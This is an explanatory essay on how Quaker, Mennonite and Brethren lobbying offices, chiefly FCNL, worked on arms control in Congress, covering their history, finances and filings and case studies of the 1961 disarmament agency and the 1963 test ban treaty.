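# Quaker and Peace Church Lobbies in Arms Control, and Whether AI Could Have an Equivalent

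## The peace churches, their lobbying offices and how Congress decides on arms

The historic peace churches are the Religious Society of Friends (the Quakers), the Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren, three Christian bodies that have traditionally rejected war. Since 1943, small offices with roots in these churches have lobbied Congress on nuclear weapons, conscription and military spending, whether or not the public cared about them at the time. Whether artificial intelligence could have a similar lobby depends first on what these offices are and whether anyone can show that they changed a decision.

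### Three churches and two attitudes to the state

The Mennonites date from the sixteenth century, the Quakers from the seventeenth and the Brethren from the eighteenth. According to Gingerich's *Historic Peace Churches* (1959), all three hold that the New Testament forbids Christians to take part in war and violence. Their shared name, "historic peace churches", comes from a conference that the Mennonite leader H. P. Krehbiel convened at Newton, Kansas, in 1935. Civilian Public Service's *The Interwar Peace Church Conferences* summarizes the delegates' joint statement, which based their peace witness on Christ's teachings, professed love for all people and allegiance to God, and treated war as sinful.

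The peace churches were small and posed little electoral threat to senators. Christianity Today's *Historic Peace Churches Seek New Evangelistic Emphasis* (1985) put six Anabaptist denominations, including the Church of the Brethren and the larger Mennonite bodies, at nearly 400,000 members in the United States and Canada together. (Anabaptists baptize adult believers rather than infants.) American Quakers numbered under 100,000 in the 1940s. These figures come from different decades, but they give a rough total of at most half a million people, compared with a US population of about 240 million in 1985. Membership did not guarantee pacifism either, since about nine in ten eligible American Quakers served in the armed forces during the Second World War.

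The Quakers began lobbying early because the English state was jailing them for worshipping outside the established church and refusing to pay tithes to its clergy. In 1660 Margaret Fell, one of the first Quakers, travelled to London and handed Charles II a declaration that protested the imprisonments and promised peaceable conduct. *A Theological Perspective on Quaker Lobbying* (Abbott 2020), a pamphlet from the educational arm of the Quaker lobby, sets out the religious reasoning. In its account, civil authority deserves respect and normally obedience, but obedience to God comes first. Every person has a divine spark, including rulers, so an official who makes a bad law still has a conscience that a visitor can reach. Dissent should therefore work by persuasion and never by coercion.

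Quakers acted on this for centuries. In 1783, 300 of them petitioned Parliament against the slave trade, according to Paul Parker, writing for British Quakers. In Pennsylvania they also took part in governing, until the French and Indian War of the 1750s brought heavy pressure to abandon their stand against war. But Abbott notes that even after American Quakers had agreed that slavery was evil, some held back the campaign against it because they thought it wrong to seek legislation alongside non-Quakers.

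Mennonites started from nearly the opposite view of government. The Mennonite Historical Society of Canada's *Church and State* says that Michael Sattler, the main writer of the Schleitheim Confession, an early Anabaptist statement of faith, taught that the state belonged to "the world". Adults who accepted baptism had left the world for the kingdom of God, so a Christian could not be a judge, a ruler or a soldier. Hans Schnell, a Swiss Brethren elder, also wrote of two separate kingdoms in about 1575, in a text reprinted in Christianity Today's *He Does Not War* (2008). Other Anabaptists, such as Pilgram Marpeck, saw some overlap between the two. Still, by the early twentieth century most North American Mennonites, who called themselves "the quiet in the land", took "nonresistance" to mean staying out of politics and protest, as *Give Us the Courage to Enter the Song* notes.

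Mennonite leaders broke this quiet mainly when the government drafted young men. They went to Washington to plead for conscientious objectors, people whose beliefs forbid them to fight. *Thirty Years of MCC-Washington Office* (Eshleman, 2001) traces these contacts back to church committees of 1917, which tried to arrange non-military service with the War Department. Between 1940 and 1967, Mennonite leaders testified 13 times before congressional committees on conscientious objection, according to *Eyes, ears — and a voice — in Washington*, a Mennonite World Review article by a later director of the Mennonite office there.

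The real change was from pleading for themselves to pleading for other people, and it needed a theological argument. Elmer Neufeld argued in 1957 that Christians who love their neighbours must take their neighbours' interests as seriously as their own, and that a letter to an official or testimony to Congress can be an act of that love. John Howard Yoder, the Mennonite theologian, argued in 1964 that Christ is lord over the state as well as the church, which gives Christians a reason to care about both the victims of unjust government and the officials who run it. Eshleman also lists causes outside theology, among them the Vietnam War, the civil rights movement, rising education, and relief programmes abroad that repeatedly conflicted with US policy. In May 1967 Congress alarmed Mennonite leaders by nearly passing a bill that would have put conscientious objectors under military control,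 and the leaders found that congressmen knew them less well than they had supposed.

### The offices and their legal forms

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) is the oldest of the organisations. Quakers set it up in 1917 to do relief work in Europe and support conscientious objectors. It later put much of its effort into peace education and protest at home, and opened a Washington office only in 1982.

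The Quaker lobby, the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), was founded at a meeting in Richmond, Indiana, on 11 June 1943. TriCollege Libraries' *Friends Committee on National Legislation Records*, the guide to FCNL's archive, traces it to an earlier Quaker committee that worked in 1940 with the officials drafting the conscription law. The guide credits that committee "in great part" for the law's broader terms for conscientious objectors. This credit may not be independent, because FCNL's own staff, above all its first executive secretary, E. Raymond Wilson, arranged most of the papers and wrote much of their history. Wilson came from the peace staff of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) and began with two colleagues in the basement of a Quaker meeting house. A General Committee drawn from the Yearly Meetings, the regional Quaker bodies, oversaw the work.

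FCNL's *Quaker Advocacy Past, Present, Future* (2023) describes the organisation as the oldest registered religious lobby in Washington. The word "registered" matters because Congress did not generally require lobbyists to register until 1946. Pew Research Center's *Lobbying for the Faithful* (2012) dates the Christian Science office to around 1900 and the Seventh-day Adventist office to 1901.

The Mennonite Central Committee (MCC), the Mennonite relief agency, opened its Washington office on 1 July 1968, according to EMU's *MCC U.S. Washington Office reflects on 50 years of advocacy* (2018). Its founders wanted a listening post. William Keeney, who drafted the founding document, later described the intended role as the church's "ears and arms, but not the mouth". But the document also told staff to interpret Mennonite concerns to government officials, which is hard to do without speaking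 for the church. Eshleman concluded after thirty years that the office had come to work much like any other religious lobby. Members were lukewarm at first. In a 1972 survey, 59% in one of the two main Mennonite denominations and 52% in the other favoured having the office. By 1989 more than 70% of Mennonites did.

The Brethren hesitated longer over having a Washington office and kept a less steady presence there. Church of the Brethren's *Washington Office* records that their national conference of 1961 adopted a report against a separate office and in favour of working through joint ones. Ralph Smeltzer nonetheless went to Washington as the church's representative and lived there from 1971 to 1976, as his wife recalled in Densho's *Mary Blocher Smeltzer Interview* (2008). Pew listed the Brethren among the churches that had since given up their Washington-area offices. In March 2012, according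 to Church of the Brethren Newsline (2012), Nathan Hosler started in a Washington post that the Brethren shared about equally with the National Council of Churches. The church now has an Office of Peacebuilding and Policy in Washington. If a durable lobby is a permanent office with paid staff that works on the same questions for decades, FCNL and MCC clearly qualify, and the Brethren qualify only in part.

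Tax law limits some of these bodies far more than others. AFSC and MCC are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return "no substantial part" of a charity's activities may be attempts to influence legislation. The Episcopal Church in Western Washington (2025) complains in its guidance that the tax authority has said very little about what counts as "substantial", so churches may lobby but cannot tell how much is too much. Many charities can instead choose fixed dollar limits, with a 25% tax on any excess (PolicyRisk, *Nonprofit Lobbying Limits*, 2026), but churches cannot.

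FCNL chose instead to be a 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby without any cap as long as the lobbying serves its public purpose, but whose donors get no deduction. It therefore also runs a 501(c)(3) Education Fund, which can take deductible gifts for training and public education. Few religious groups in Washington have a lobbying arm of this type. In the Pew survey described in Mother Jones' *Study* (2011), ten groups were 501(c)(4)s and 26 paired the two forms, while over 80% were 501(c)(3)s.

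Charities are also barred outright from taking sides in elections. From 1970, MCC's Washington office published a yearly record of how members of Congress had voted. After 1995 it published the record only every second year, because it feared that MCC might lose its tax status if the record came out in an election year.

### Where a lobby can reach a decision on arms

Treaties are the hardest measures to get approved. The president negotiates them, but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block a treaty. Supporters nearly always need votes from both parties. The House has no vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings and drafts the resolution of consent, and senators can attach conditions to it, so a lobby can try to influence the wording as well as the votes.

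Congress makes most other decisions on arms through yearly defence bills. The Armed Services Committees of the two chambers first write an authorization bill, which sets policy, approves weapons programmes and recommends funding levels. Different committees then write separate appropriations bills, which provide the money. A missile that is authorized but receives no appropriation is not built. The Department of Energy builds nuclear warheads, so the money for them is in a different appropriations bill from the Pentagon's. Lobbies on either side of an issue can therefore try another committee if they lose in one.

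Amendments let a small lobby focus most precisely on what it wants changed. In committee or on the floor, a member can propose to cut funding, cancel a weapon or forbid spending on a named purpose. An amendment passes by a simple majority, although opponents in the Senate can often force its supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. The House and Senate must then agree on one text, and a provision that passed in one chamber may be dropped during negotiations. The president can still veto the final bill.

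Hearings come earlier and decide nothing by themselves. Witnesses can present facts and objections to the members who will draft the bill, and their requests become part of a dated public record. MCC could bring relief workers home from a war zone to testify, which few defence lobbyists could match, though Eshleman found that other churches did the same.

The MCC office's voting records show how much attention it gave to defence. Of the 355 votes from 1970 to 1997 that it chose to include, 41% concerned the use of force, military spending levels, particular weapons, military aid or the draft.

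### Four tests of influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the lobby. Nobody can observe the second half of that comparison. Historians approach it by process tracing, which means working out each step that a causal claim implies and checking it against documents and testimony. For a lobby, the steps come down to four tests:

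1. The lobby acted before the decision.
2. What it requested matches the outcome.
3. Independent participants credit it.
4. Other forces would not have been enough without it.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check but the least informative for a long-lived lobby, because an office that has asked for lower military spending every year since the 1940s has acted before every cut. Only a specific, dated effort on the decision in question counts.

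Pacifists routinely ask for less than they want, which makes it harder to match their requests to outcomes. In 1984 Delton Franz, the first director of the MCC office, told an interviewer that the office preferred a cut in military spending but was backing a freeze because only the freeze made it relevant. His successor, Daryl Byler, objected to all arms transfers but supported a bill that would only restrict them. A fair assessment compares the outcome with what the lobby asked Congress for at the time. Otherwise, the office would be judged to have failed every time Congress compromised, or credited with any small step in its direction.

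Outside credit for a lobby's influence should come from someone who took part in the decision and has no stake in the lobby's reputation. Quaker accounts often lack such a witness. Quakers in the World's *Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL)* calls FCNL "instrumental" in creating the Peace Corps in 1961, while Pew, which has less reason to flatter FCNL, says it "helped push" for the agency. The same Quaker account reports that 21 senators wrote in 1964 to thank Richard Taylor, who was working with FCNL, for his help in passing the Civil Rights Act. That is better evidence, but the letter may have been a courtesy, and it does not show whether any of the 21 had been undecided.

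Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon's legislative director called FCNL's Edward Snyder the best of all the lobbyists and said the senator would telephone him. Eshleman, who repeats the remark, also reports that Hatfield sided with the MCC office in 85% of votes over 25 years and was once described as "close to a pacifist". Hatfield plainly trusted Snyder, but he would probably have cast most of those votes anyway, so the praise for Snyder is limited evidence of his influence.

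That is why the fourth test is the hardest to meet. From 1970 to 1997, the average House Democrat sided with the MCC office on 72% of the votes it selected and the average Republican on 24%, so a change in the party balance could produce the result the office wanted without any lobbying. Of 32 religious offices in a study that Eshleman cites, 24 leaned liberal, and as a group these also opposed the MX missile and backed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, as MCC did. If any one of these offices had been absent, the others would have remained, along with the scientists, the unions, the marchers, the president's own aims and the cost of the weapon.

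Process tracing can still reduce the doubt about whether a lobby changed the result. The strongest evidence would come from a close vote in which a few members had opposed the lobby's position, met its staff or constituents who supported it, changed their minds and left papers explaining why. If the vote was lopsided, even several members who provably changed their minds would not have altered the result. Asking whether the result would have been different without a lobby can also understate its influence, since two groups may each have done enough to win, and removing either one would then have changed nothing. Paul Peachey, who extended the Gingerich article in 1990, conceded that the effectiveness of the peace churches' joint efforts was "not readily assessed".

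Long horizons make it even harder to attribute results to the lobby. Wilson wanted Quakers to work for causes that, in words FCNL still displays, "cannot be won in the future unless the goals are staked out now". If he was right, some of the lobby's effect would appear decades after the lobbying, by which time elections, wars or other campaigns could have produced the same result.

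## Money, staff and decision-making in the records of these offices

A lobby whose goals may take decades must pay its staff and keep its members interested through years when Congress ignores it. FCNL's records are the best guide to how a peace church lobby does this, because FCNL registers its lobbyists, files its own tax return and publishes its rules for choosing issues. An officer signs the tax return under penalty of perjury, so its figures are more trustworthy than FCNL's newsletters, which can get even dates wrong. FCNL's *2026 Report to Yearly Meetings* (2026) dates Congress's repeal of the Iraq war authorizations to October 2025, but FCNL (2025) wrote that December that the final vote was still to come.

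### A two-year cycle at FCNL

FCNL chooses its issues by discernment, the Quaker practice of reaching a common position through worship and discussion, without a vote. The current round began on 1 January 2026, when the Policy Committee wrote to Quaker congregations about the Congress that will sit in 2027 and 2028. It asked each congregation to read FCNL's standing policy statement and then consider how Quakers should influence the government today, which issues should come first, and "Where is the Spirit leading us?" The committee's 13 members come from 11 regional bodies, none with more than two seats.

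Congregations had until 17 April to answer. On the reply form, each group could list up to five priorities, each in no more than 30 words and tied to a section of the policy statement. FCNL did not ask the groups to rank their priorities.

FCNL's policy statement, *The World We Seek* (2026), limits what the priorities process can change. It holds that no war is justified, calls for the elimination of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, opposes conscription and draft registration, and urges the United States to take some steps toward disarmament without waiting for other countries. A congregation can ask FCNL to put nuclear weapons ahead of immigration, but it can't use the process to make FCNL support a new missile.

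By August the Policy Committee had drafted seven priorities from the replies. One of the seven in FCNL's *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) covers most of arms control: reducing military spending, ending military aid to other countries, eliminating nuclear weapons, and addressing Congress's role in decisions on military action and new weapons. The other six concern climate; diplomacy and humanitarian aid; human rights and immigration; elections; basic needs and wages; and Indigenous peoples. In the preamble, FCNL names artificial intelligence as a concern across all its work.

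FCNL's *Discern Quaker Legislative Priorities 2026* slightly overstates the role of congregations when it tells them that they set the priorities. FCNL's staff and governors also send in suggestions, and because nobody ranks the replies or counts votes, the committee has to judge which concerns are strongest. An outsider would find it hard to check how closely the draft follows what the congregations wrote.

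FCNL's General Committee will consider the draft at its annual meeting on 12–14 November 2026, which more than 400 Quakers and others usually attend. If the committee approves the priorities, staff will lobby on them from January 2027 until the end of 2028, so a congregation that replied in April 2026 will have helped set the agenda for work done more than two and a half years later.

Staff then choose the bills, and they have plenty of discretion because the draft text makes the work depend on legislative opportunities, expertise and money. For instance, the policy statement's opposition to draft registration led to work on a Senate bill to repeal the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind registration. FCNL's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists that bill and a No Nuclear Testing Act, which is a much smaller request than the elimination of nuclear weapons. Staff therefore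 decide which partial measures are worth pursuing on subjects that the congregations helped choose.

### Income, reserves and the sister charity

FCNL reported income of $5.33 million in its annual IRS *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025. Contributions and grants made up $4.89 million of this, or 92%, while investments brought in $316,000 and programmes about $120,000. FCNL reported no membership dues. It also reported no fees to professional fundraisers, but fundraising still took $1.10 million, or 29% of its spending.

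FCNL's annual report, *Persisting for Peace and Justice* (2024), lists bequests, foundation gifts and gifts in memory of people separately. A large bequest can raise a year's income whatever the public thinks about peace at the time, but FCNL can't count on another the next year. Contributions fell from $6.87 million to $4.89 million between the last two tax years.

Spending has changed much less than income. The earliest figures below come from InfluenceWatch's *Friends Committee on National Legislation*, a profile that describes FCNL's policies as left-of-center. The middle ones come from ProPublica's *Friends Committee On National Legislation*, a summary of FCNL's tax filings. All the figures exclude the lobby's sister charity.

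| Year | Income | Spending | Total assets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.07m | $4.33m | $5.25m | InfluenceWatch |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | $7.12m | $4.26m | $12.6m | ProPublica |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | $5.33m | $3.86m | $13.6m | IRS |

In 2020 FCNL spent $1.26 million more than it received. When its income more than doubled, it saved most of the extra money instead of expanding to match. By June 2025 it had net assets of $7.27 million, equal to nearly two years of spending at the latest rate. Part of this money is in endowments, so FCNL may not be free to spend all of it in a bad year.

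The FCNL Education Fund, the lobby's sister charity, is the richer of the two. Cause IQ's *Friends Committee on National Legislation* lists the Fund's assets as $37.4 million in the year to June 2023, when the Fund spent $6.77 million and took in $4.60 million. The Fund had no employees, so the lobby's staff presumably do much of its work.

The size of FCNL's staff is hard to state exactly. In 2023 Bridget Moix, FCNL's general secretary, told its social media editor that it had a staff of 65. The tax return lists 81 employees for 2024, but that includes everyone on the payroll at any point in the year. FCNL spent $2.68 million on pay and benefits, about $33,000 for each of the 81, which is very little for Washington. Either many of them worked for only part of the year or the Education Fund paid a share of their wages, and probably both.

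### How much lobbying the filings record

US law requires registered lobbies to report their spending, issues and lobbyists every quarter. Legis1, a site that analyses these reports, says FCNL spent $1.0 million on lobbying from July to September 2025 and had 23 in-house lobbyists. The spending figure relies on Legis1's account, but the number of lobbyists can be checked against FCNL's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 22 October, which names 20 different people. congress.wiki also lists an amended third-quarter report, which may account for the other three.

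FCNL's list of lobbyists has since become shorter. FCNL named 16 on the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March and 17 for April to June. The number listed under defence, however, was eight in both the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then rose to ten in the second quarter.

At $1.0 million a quarter, FCNL's lobbying would cost about $4 million a year. All federal lobbying in 2025 came to $5.08 billion, so FCNL's share was:

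$4 million ÷ $5,080 million ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

Bloomberg Government put the total higher, at $5.3 billion, which hardly changes the answer. But FCNL's $4 million is roughly 12 times the average of about $320,000 for the 15,768 organisations that reported lobbying in 2025. According to Legis1, the Council for a Livable World, which lobbies on nuclear weapons, reported only $40,000 for the first quarter of 2025.

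The comparison with the Council overstates FCNL's spending on arms control, because FCNL's total covers all its issues. In the third quarter of 2025 its lobbyists worked in 11 areas, including immigration, taxes, energy and farm policy. All eight people listed under defence were also listed under the budget, and most were listed under foreign relations too. Lobbies do not have to divide their spending by issue, so the reports do not show how much of the $1.0 million went to arms control.

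The bigger problem with the $4 million is that it exceeds the $3.86 million FCNL reported on its tax return as its total spending, including fundraising, for the year to June 2025. Only $886,000 of that spending went to what the return calls legislative and educational activities. FCNL also told the IRS that only "a small portion" of its lobbyists' work is direct lobbying, meaning contact with a lawmaker to influence a bill.

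Several things could explain the mismatch. The two periods only partly overlap, and one busy quarter may be a poor guide to a year. Lobbies can choose among three accounting methods, and FCNL may be including costs that the Education Fund pays. Legis1 also records $57.3 million since 2003, or about $2.5 million a year (less if it counts amended reports twice), which suggests that $1.0 million was a high quarter. The $4 million is best read as an upper estimate of the cost of an operation that includes research, planning and coalition work as well as direct contact with Congress.

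The lists of bills are more useful than the financial figures for tracing influence. They are public and dated, which helps with the test of timing, but they do not record whom the lobbyists met or whether FCNL supported a bill. In autumn 2025, FCNL was still listing the 2024 farm bill and other bills that had died when the previous Congress ended in January. A bill's appearance on the list is therefore weak evidence that FCNL did serious work on it that quarter.

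Filings are an even poorer guide to the other peace church offices. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An office whose one advocate lobbies for part of the week could easily spend less than that. The disclosure law also exempts most churches' own contacts with Congress. A Mennonite or Brethren office may therefore lobby Congress actively without appearing in the register, so its absence would not show that it had closed or cut its staff. The total budgets of AFSC and MCC would overstate their lobbying of Congress, since both run large programmes unrelated to it.

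### Volunteers, young staff and long careers

FCNL spends more on organising people outside Washington than on its lobbyists' programme. Advocacy and outreach cost $1.33 million in the year to June 2025, one and a half times as much as legislative and educational activities. This work centres on Advocacy Teams, groups of local volunteers whom FCNL trains to build relationships with their own members of Congress. FCNL had teams in 44 states in 2023, and by April 2026 it reported more than 130 teams covering all 50.

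About 1,500 people belong to the teams, and FCNL claims a wider network of some 80,000. It also says that more than 3,250 people lobbied with it in 2025, or about six per member of Congress if they were spread evenly. Six votes are too few to worry a politician, so anything these volunteers achieve must come from what they say, whom they bring with them or how often they return.

The teams have recently tried to bring more important people with them. FCNL's *Advocacy Teams Organize Faith Leaders for Peace* (2026) describes how more than a dozen teams wrote a letter with FCNL's staff, which volunteers took to nearby clergy and other religious leaders. One advocate in Virginia dropped in on a pastor, who signed and later joined the team on a lobby visit. By early summer, more than 600 leaders in ten districts or states had signed. The teams sent the letters to congressional offices and asked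 for meetings, and between May and August they made 23 lobby visits at nine events. Four members of the House met them in person.

Some of the teams are tiny. The Nebraska team set out to persuade Don Bacon, a Republican in a closely divided district, to vote for a resolution against war with Iran. Two of its five members lived in his district, and earlier visits had discouraged them all. A paid lobbyist in Washington would struggle to replace even those two, because Bacon answers to the voters there.

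FCNL spends a further $356,000 a year on programmes for young adults. It pays assistants for 11 months of work and training in Washington and holds a lobbying weekend that brings more than 350 students and other volunteers to Capitol Hill. A separate scheme, the Advocacy Corps, trains 20 young adults who each spend nine months organising and lobbying on a single issue. In 2026 the tenth group was working on immigration. These programmes give FCNL cheap labour and future staff, and they introduce lobbying to people who might otherwise only have marched.

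Other staff stayed for most of their working lives. Edward Snyder, the lobbyist whom Senator Hatfield used to telephone, took a law degree at Yale in 1951 and joined FCNL's staff in 1955. He retired as executive secretary in 1990, according to *Edward F. Snyder Papers* (White, 2011). After 35 years there, nearly six Senate terms, he could remember what a congressional office had promised in an earlier arms debate when most of its staff could not. In private life, he and his wife withheld taxes that would have paid for the Vietnam War.

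FCNL still has some of this continuity. Moix first appeared on its lobbying reports in 2003 and now leads the organization, but Legis1 lists her on only 30 of its 84 reports, so she almost certainly did not lobby there continuously. Lower-ranking staff move on quickly. Of the 20 lobbyists listed for the third quarter of 2025, seven were no longer listed by the second quarter of 2026, and four new names had appeared. Some of the seven may have been assistants whose 11-month terms had ended.

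### Why the offices survive, and what might give them influence

Financial reserves, steady spending and recruits willing to work for modest pay help FCNL survive. Its ties to congregations probably matter as much. Every two years it asks hundreds of them what it should do, which gives them reason to see the lobby as their own. FCNL (2024) describes the resulting priorities as "prophetic and values-based", so donors who accept that description can feel their money was well spent without a victory every session. A group that raised money by promising to stop a particular missile would have more trouble keeping donors after losing the vote, and perhaps even more after winning it.

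FCNL's legal form seems less important for survival than one might expect, since MCC kept its Washington office open for at least fifty years despite the limit on lobbying by charities. A supportive church is not enough either, since the Brethren had one and still gave up their Washington office for a time. With so few cases, it is hard to be sure which features an office could do without. The offices that survived also left the best records, and others may have done much the same things and failed.

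None of this shows whether members of Congress listen. An office could have two years of reserves and still lose every vote. Influence more plausibly comes from constituents in an undecided member's district and from lobbyists whom congressional staff have trusted for years. FCNL has some of both, but its records mostly cover numbers of visits and volunteers rather than changed votes.

FCNL's wide range of issues may help it survive while making it less effective on arms control. When arms control stalls, its staff can work on immigration or Native American affairs, and donors who care about those subjects have a reason to keep giving. But its nuclear weapons lobbyists must also follow the federal budget, and often several wars, so they have less time to win over any one senator. A group with a tenth of FCNL's money that worked only on nuclear weapons might know that senator better.

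## Case histories on nuclear testing and nuclear weapons

Reserves, trained volunteers and trusted lobbyists matter to arms control only if they change what Congress decides. Seven cases between 1961 and 2025 help show whether they do. Nearly all the evidence concerns FCNL, since MCC had no Washington office until 1968.

The margin of a vote limits how much one lobby could have mattered. The number of members who would have had to change sides to reverse the result varies widely, because treaties need a two-thirds majority and amendments do not.

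| Decision | Vote | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate keeps the disarmament agency's research powers, 1961 | 46–43 | 2 |
| Senate consents to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | 15 |
| House votes for a testing moratorium, 1992 | 237–167 | 35 |
| Senate votes for a testing moratorium, 1992 | 68–26 | 21 |
| Senate rejects the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 19 |
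| Senate consents to New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 7 |

Campaigners may have helped to create a wide margin, so its size does not prove that their lobbying was wasted. The table omits two cases because no single vote measures support for either. Congress defunded two warheads through its spending bills and extended radiation compensation as part of a much larger act.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961

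On 26 September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small federal body that would study disarmament, advise the president and help run negotiations with the Soviet Union. This is the best documented of the seven cases, because FCNL's papers survive, a close vote was recorded, and people who worked at the agency left recollections.

Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had accused the Eisenhower administration of having fewer than 100 people studying disarmament. He founded the agency to keep a campaign promise, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). John J. McCloy, an elder statesman respected by both parties, advised him on its design. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1961), Kennedy promised that the agency's director would take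 part in every National Security Council meeting on disarmament.

If FCNL helped create the agency, its staff must have pressed for it before the bill was final, reached either the drafters or undecided members of Congress, and led at least one of them to act differently.

*Box DG 047*, a Swarthmore College Peace Collection catalogue of FCNL's correspondence, confirms the early effort. It lists a 1961 letter in which Wilson, still FCNL's executive secretary, asked McCloy for an appointment. Edward Snyder, then on Wilson's staff, sent the government's existing disarmament office a set of FCNL statements going back to 1943. On 10 May a group of Quakers interviewed Richard Goodwin, a White House aide. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection, Wilson also wrote to one of the disarmament officials about what various churches were doing on disarmament.

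Quakers may have reached McCloy even earlier. Friends Historical Library's *United Nations, Quaker Program minutes and reports, 1961* lists an interview with him dated 13 March, more than three months before Kennedy sent the bill to Congress at the end of June. This suggests that Quakers had access to the right people early enough to influence the bill, but a request for an appointment doesn't prove that McCloy granted it, let alone that he took any advice.

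In one letter, Wilson passed on a suggestion from Henry Bernstein that a "National Peace Agency" should be able to give universities, associations and labour unions grants for pilot projects that tackled the causes of war. Myer Feldman, a White House aide, wrote back to thank Wilson. The reply shows that the idea reached the president's staff, but White House aides also thank people for many ideas that are never adopted.

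FCNL was also working through Congress. On 13 June Wilson counted 185 members of the House and 57 senators whom his staff had interviewed since January 1960, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *E. Raymond Wilson writes about meetings with senators and congress members*. Stuart Innerst, who held a post called "Friend in Washington", had done much of the interviewing. The total equalled about two-fifths of the House and more than half of the Senate, though the office had only a few staff. The interviews spanned an election and presumably covered all of FCNL's subjects, so fewer members probably discussed the agency. But FCNL also kept a file of letters on how members of both chambers viewed the agency, which suggests that someone was tracking likely votes.

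The bill then moved quickly. *Disarmament Agency* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1961) prints three days of hearings, from 14 to 16 August, on a "U.S. Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security". The House hearings opened on 24 August under a more cautious title, *To establish United States Arms Control Agency* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 1961). Pacifists would have preferred the Senate's wording, but the agency's final name included both "arms control" and "disarmament".

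The closest vote came on 8 September, on an amendment by Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona to strip the agency of its authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies on disarmament. Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* records 43 votes for the amendment and 46 against. If two of the 46 had changed sides, Congress might have set up the agency without that authority. Support for outside research was also close to what Wilson had sent to the White House, although his correspondent's plan for grants to unions went much further.

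If FCNL made a difference in 1961, it was most likely in this vote. Comparing the 46 names with the senators FCNL interviewed and with its file on their attitudes would help test this. A senator who had doubts in the spring and voted against Goldwater's amendment in September would be worth investigating. His vote still would not prove that FCNL influenced him, because Kennedy also opposed the amendment and had much more to offer senators than FCNL did.

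The bill had other active supporters. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the disarmament subcommittee, introduced it, and Eleanor Roosevelt endorsed it in a newspaper column of 28 August (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1961). On the day of Goldwater's amendment, Muskie (1961), in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, argued that the United States had often come to negotiations disorganized and badly prepared, which a senator could accept without agreeing with Quakers about anything else.

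No independent participant is on record crediting the peace churches. Krepon's *ACDA*, a short history by a former employee of the agency, credits McCloy with overseeing the drafting of the law and does not mention the churches. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) credits the Kennedy administration and senators led by Humphrey. FCNL's own list of achievements has no entry for ACDA, though it reports that Representative Henry Reuss called FCNL's part in creating the Peace Corps, also in 1961, "pivotal". The closest thing to outside recognition is a photograph of President Johnson giving Snyder a pen just after signing a 1965 law that extended the agency's life, though presidents give out many such pens.

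Public support from pacifists might even have hurt the bill. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, warned Congress that the agency could become "a sort of bureau of beatniks", and Kennedy put senior Republicans in charge partly to reassure people like him. FCNL may therefore have contributed most through private conversations, which leave few records. That plausibly explains why the evidence of its influence is thin, but it doesn't show that FCNL had influence.

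Wilson published a history of the lobby, *Uphill for Peace: Quaker Impact on Congress*, in 1975 (University of Pennsylvania Libraries). A founder's memoir can identify meetings and members worth checking, but it is not independent evidence that the lobby deserves credit. Snyder (2015), in *Nine Conclusions on Ed Snyder's 90th Birthday*, called leadership in forming and sustaining coalitions one of FCNL's most important roles. If he was right, FCNL's contribution would be hard to separate from that of its allies, even when an effort succeeded.

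FCNL acted in time, and Congress created roughly the kind of agency FCNL wanted. But the president and the relevant Senate subcommittee chairman wanted one too, and *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* describes the bill as sweeping through Congress with large majorities. ACDA would almost certainly have existed without the Quakers, though it is less certain that it would have kept its research powers.

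### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Two years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls this the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides of the Cold War. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963.

After the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in nuclear testing in 1961, AFSC's leaders urged Kennedy not to follow. In *Open Letter to POTUS*, Evans and Bell (1961) asked him to postpone tests indefinitely and submit the issue to the United Nations General Assembly. The United States tested underground on 15 September and resumed atmospheric tests the following April. On 1 May 1962, days after the atmospheric tests began, Snyder and a Quaker delegation met Kennedy and then held a press conference, according to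 FCNL's *Remembering Ed Snyder*. Few lobbies of FCNL's size get to meet a president, but nothing indicates that the meeting changed his mind.

The fullest rival explanation comes from James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA. He writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the technical obstacle was distinguishing small underground explosions from earthquakes, which instruments of the time could not do reliably. A ban on all tests would therefore need inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow resisted. In the summer of 1962 ACDA drafted a limited treaty that did not cover underground tests. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed it alongside a complete ban, as a fallback if the Soviet Union refused inspections.

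Even then the Soviet Union refused for nearly a year. Goodby credits Kennedy's personal interest, steady pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the decision to send special envoys to Moscow. He adds that the Cuban missile crisis is generally thought to be the main reason for Nikita Khrushchev's renewed interest. The treaty also had opponents in Washington, where the heads of the armed services each said in July 1963 that it was not in the national interest.

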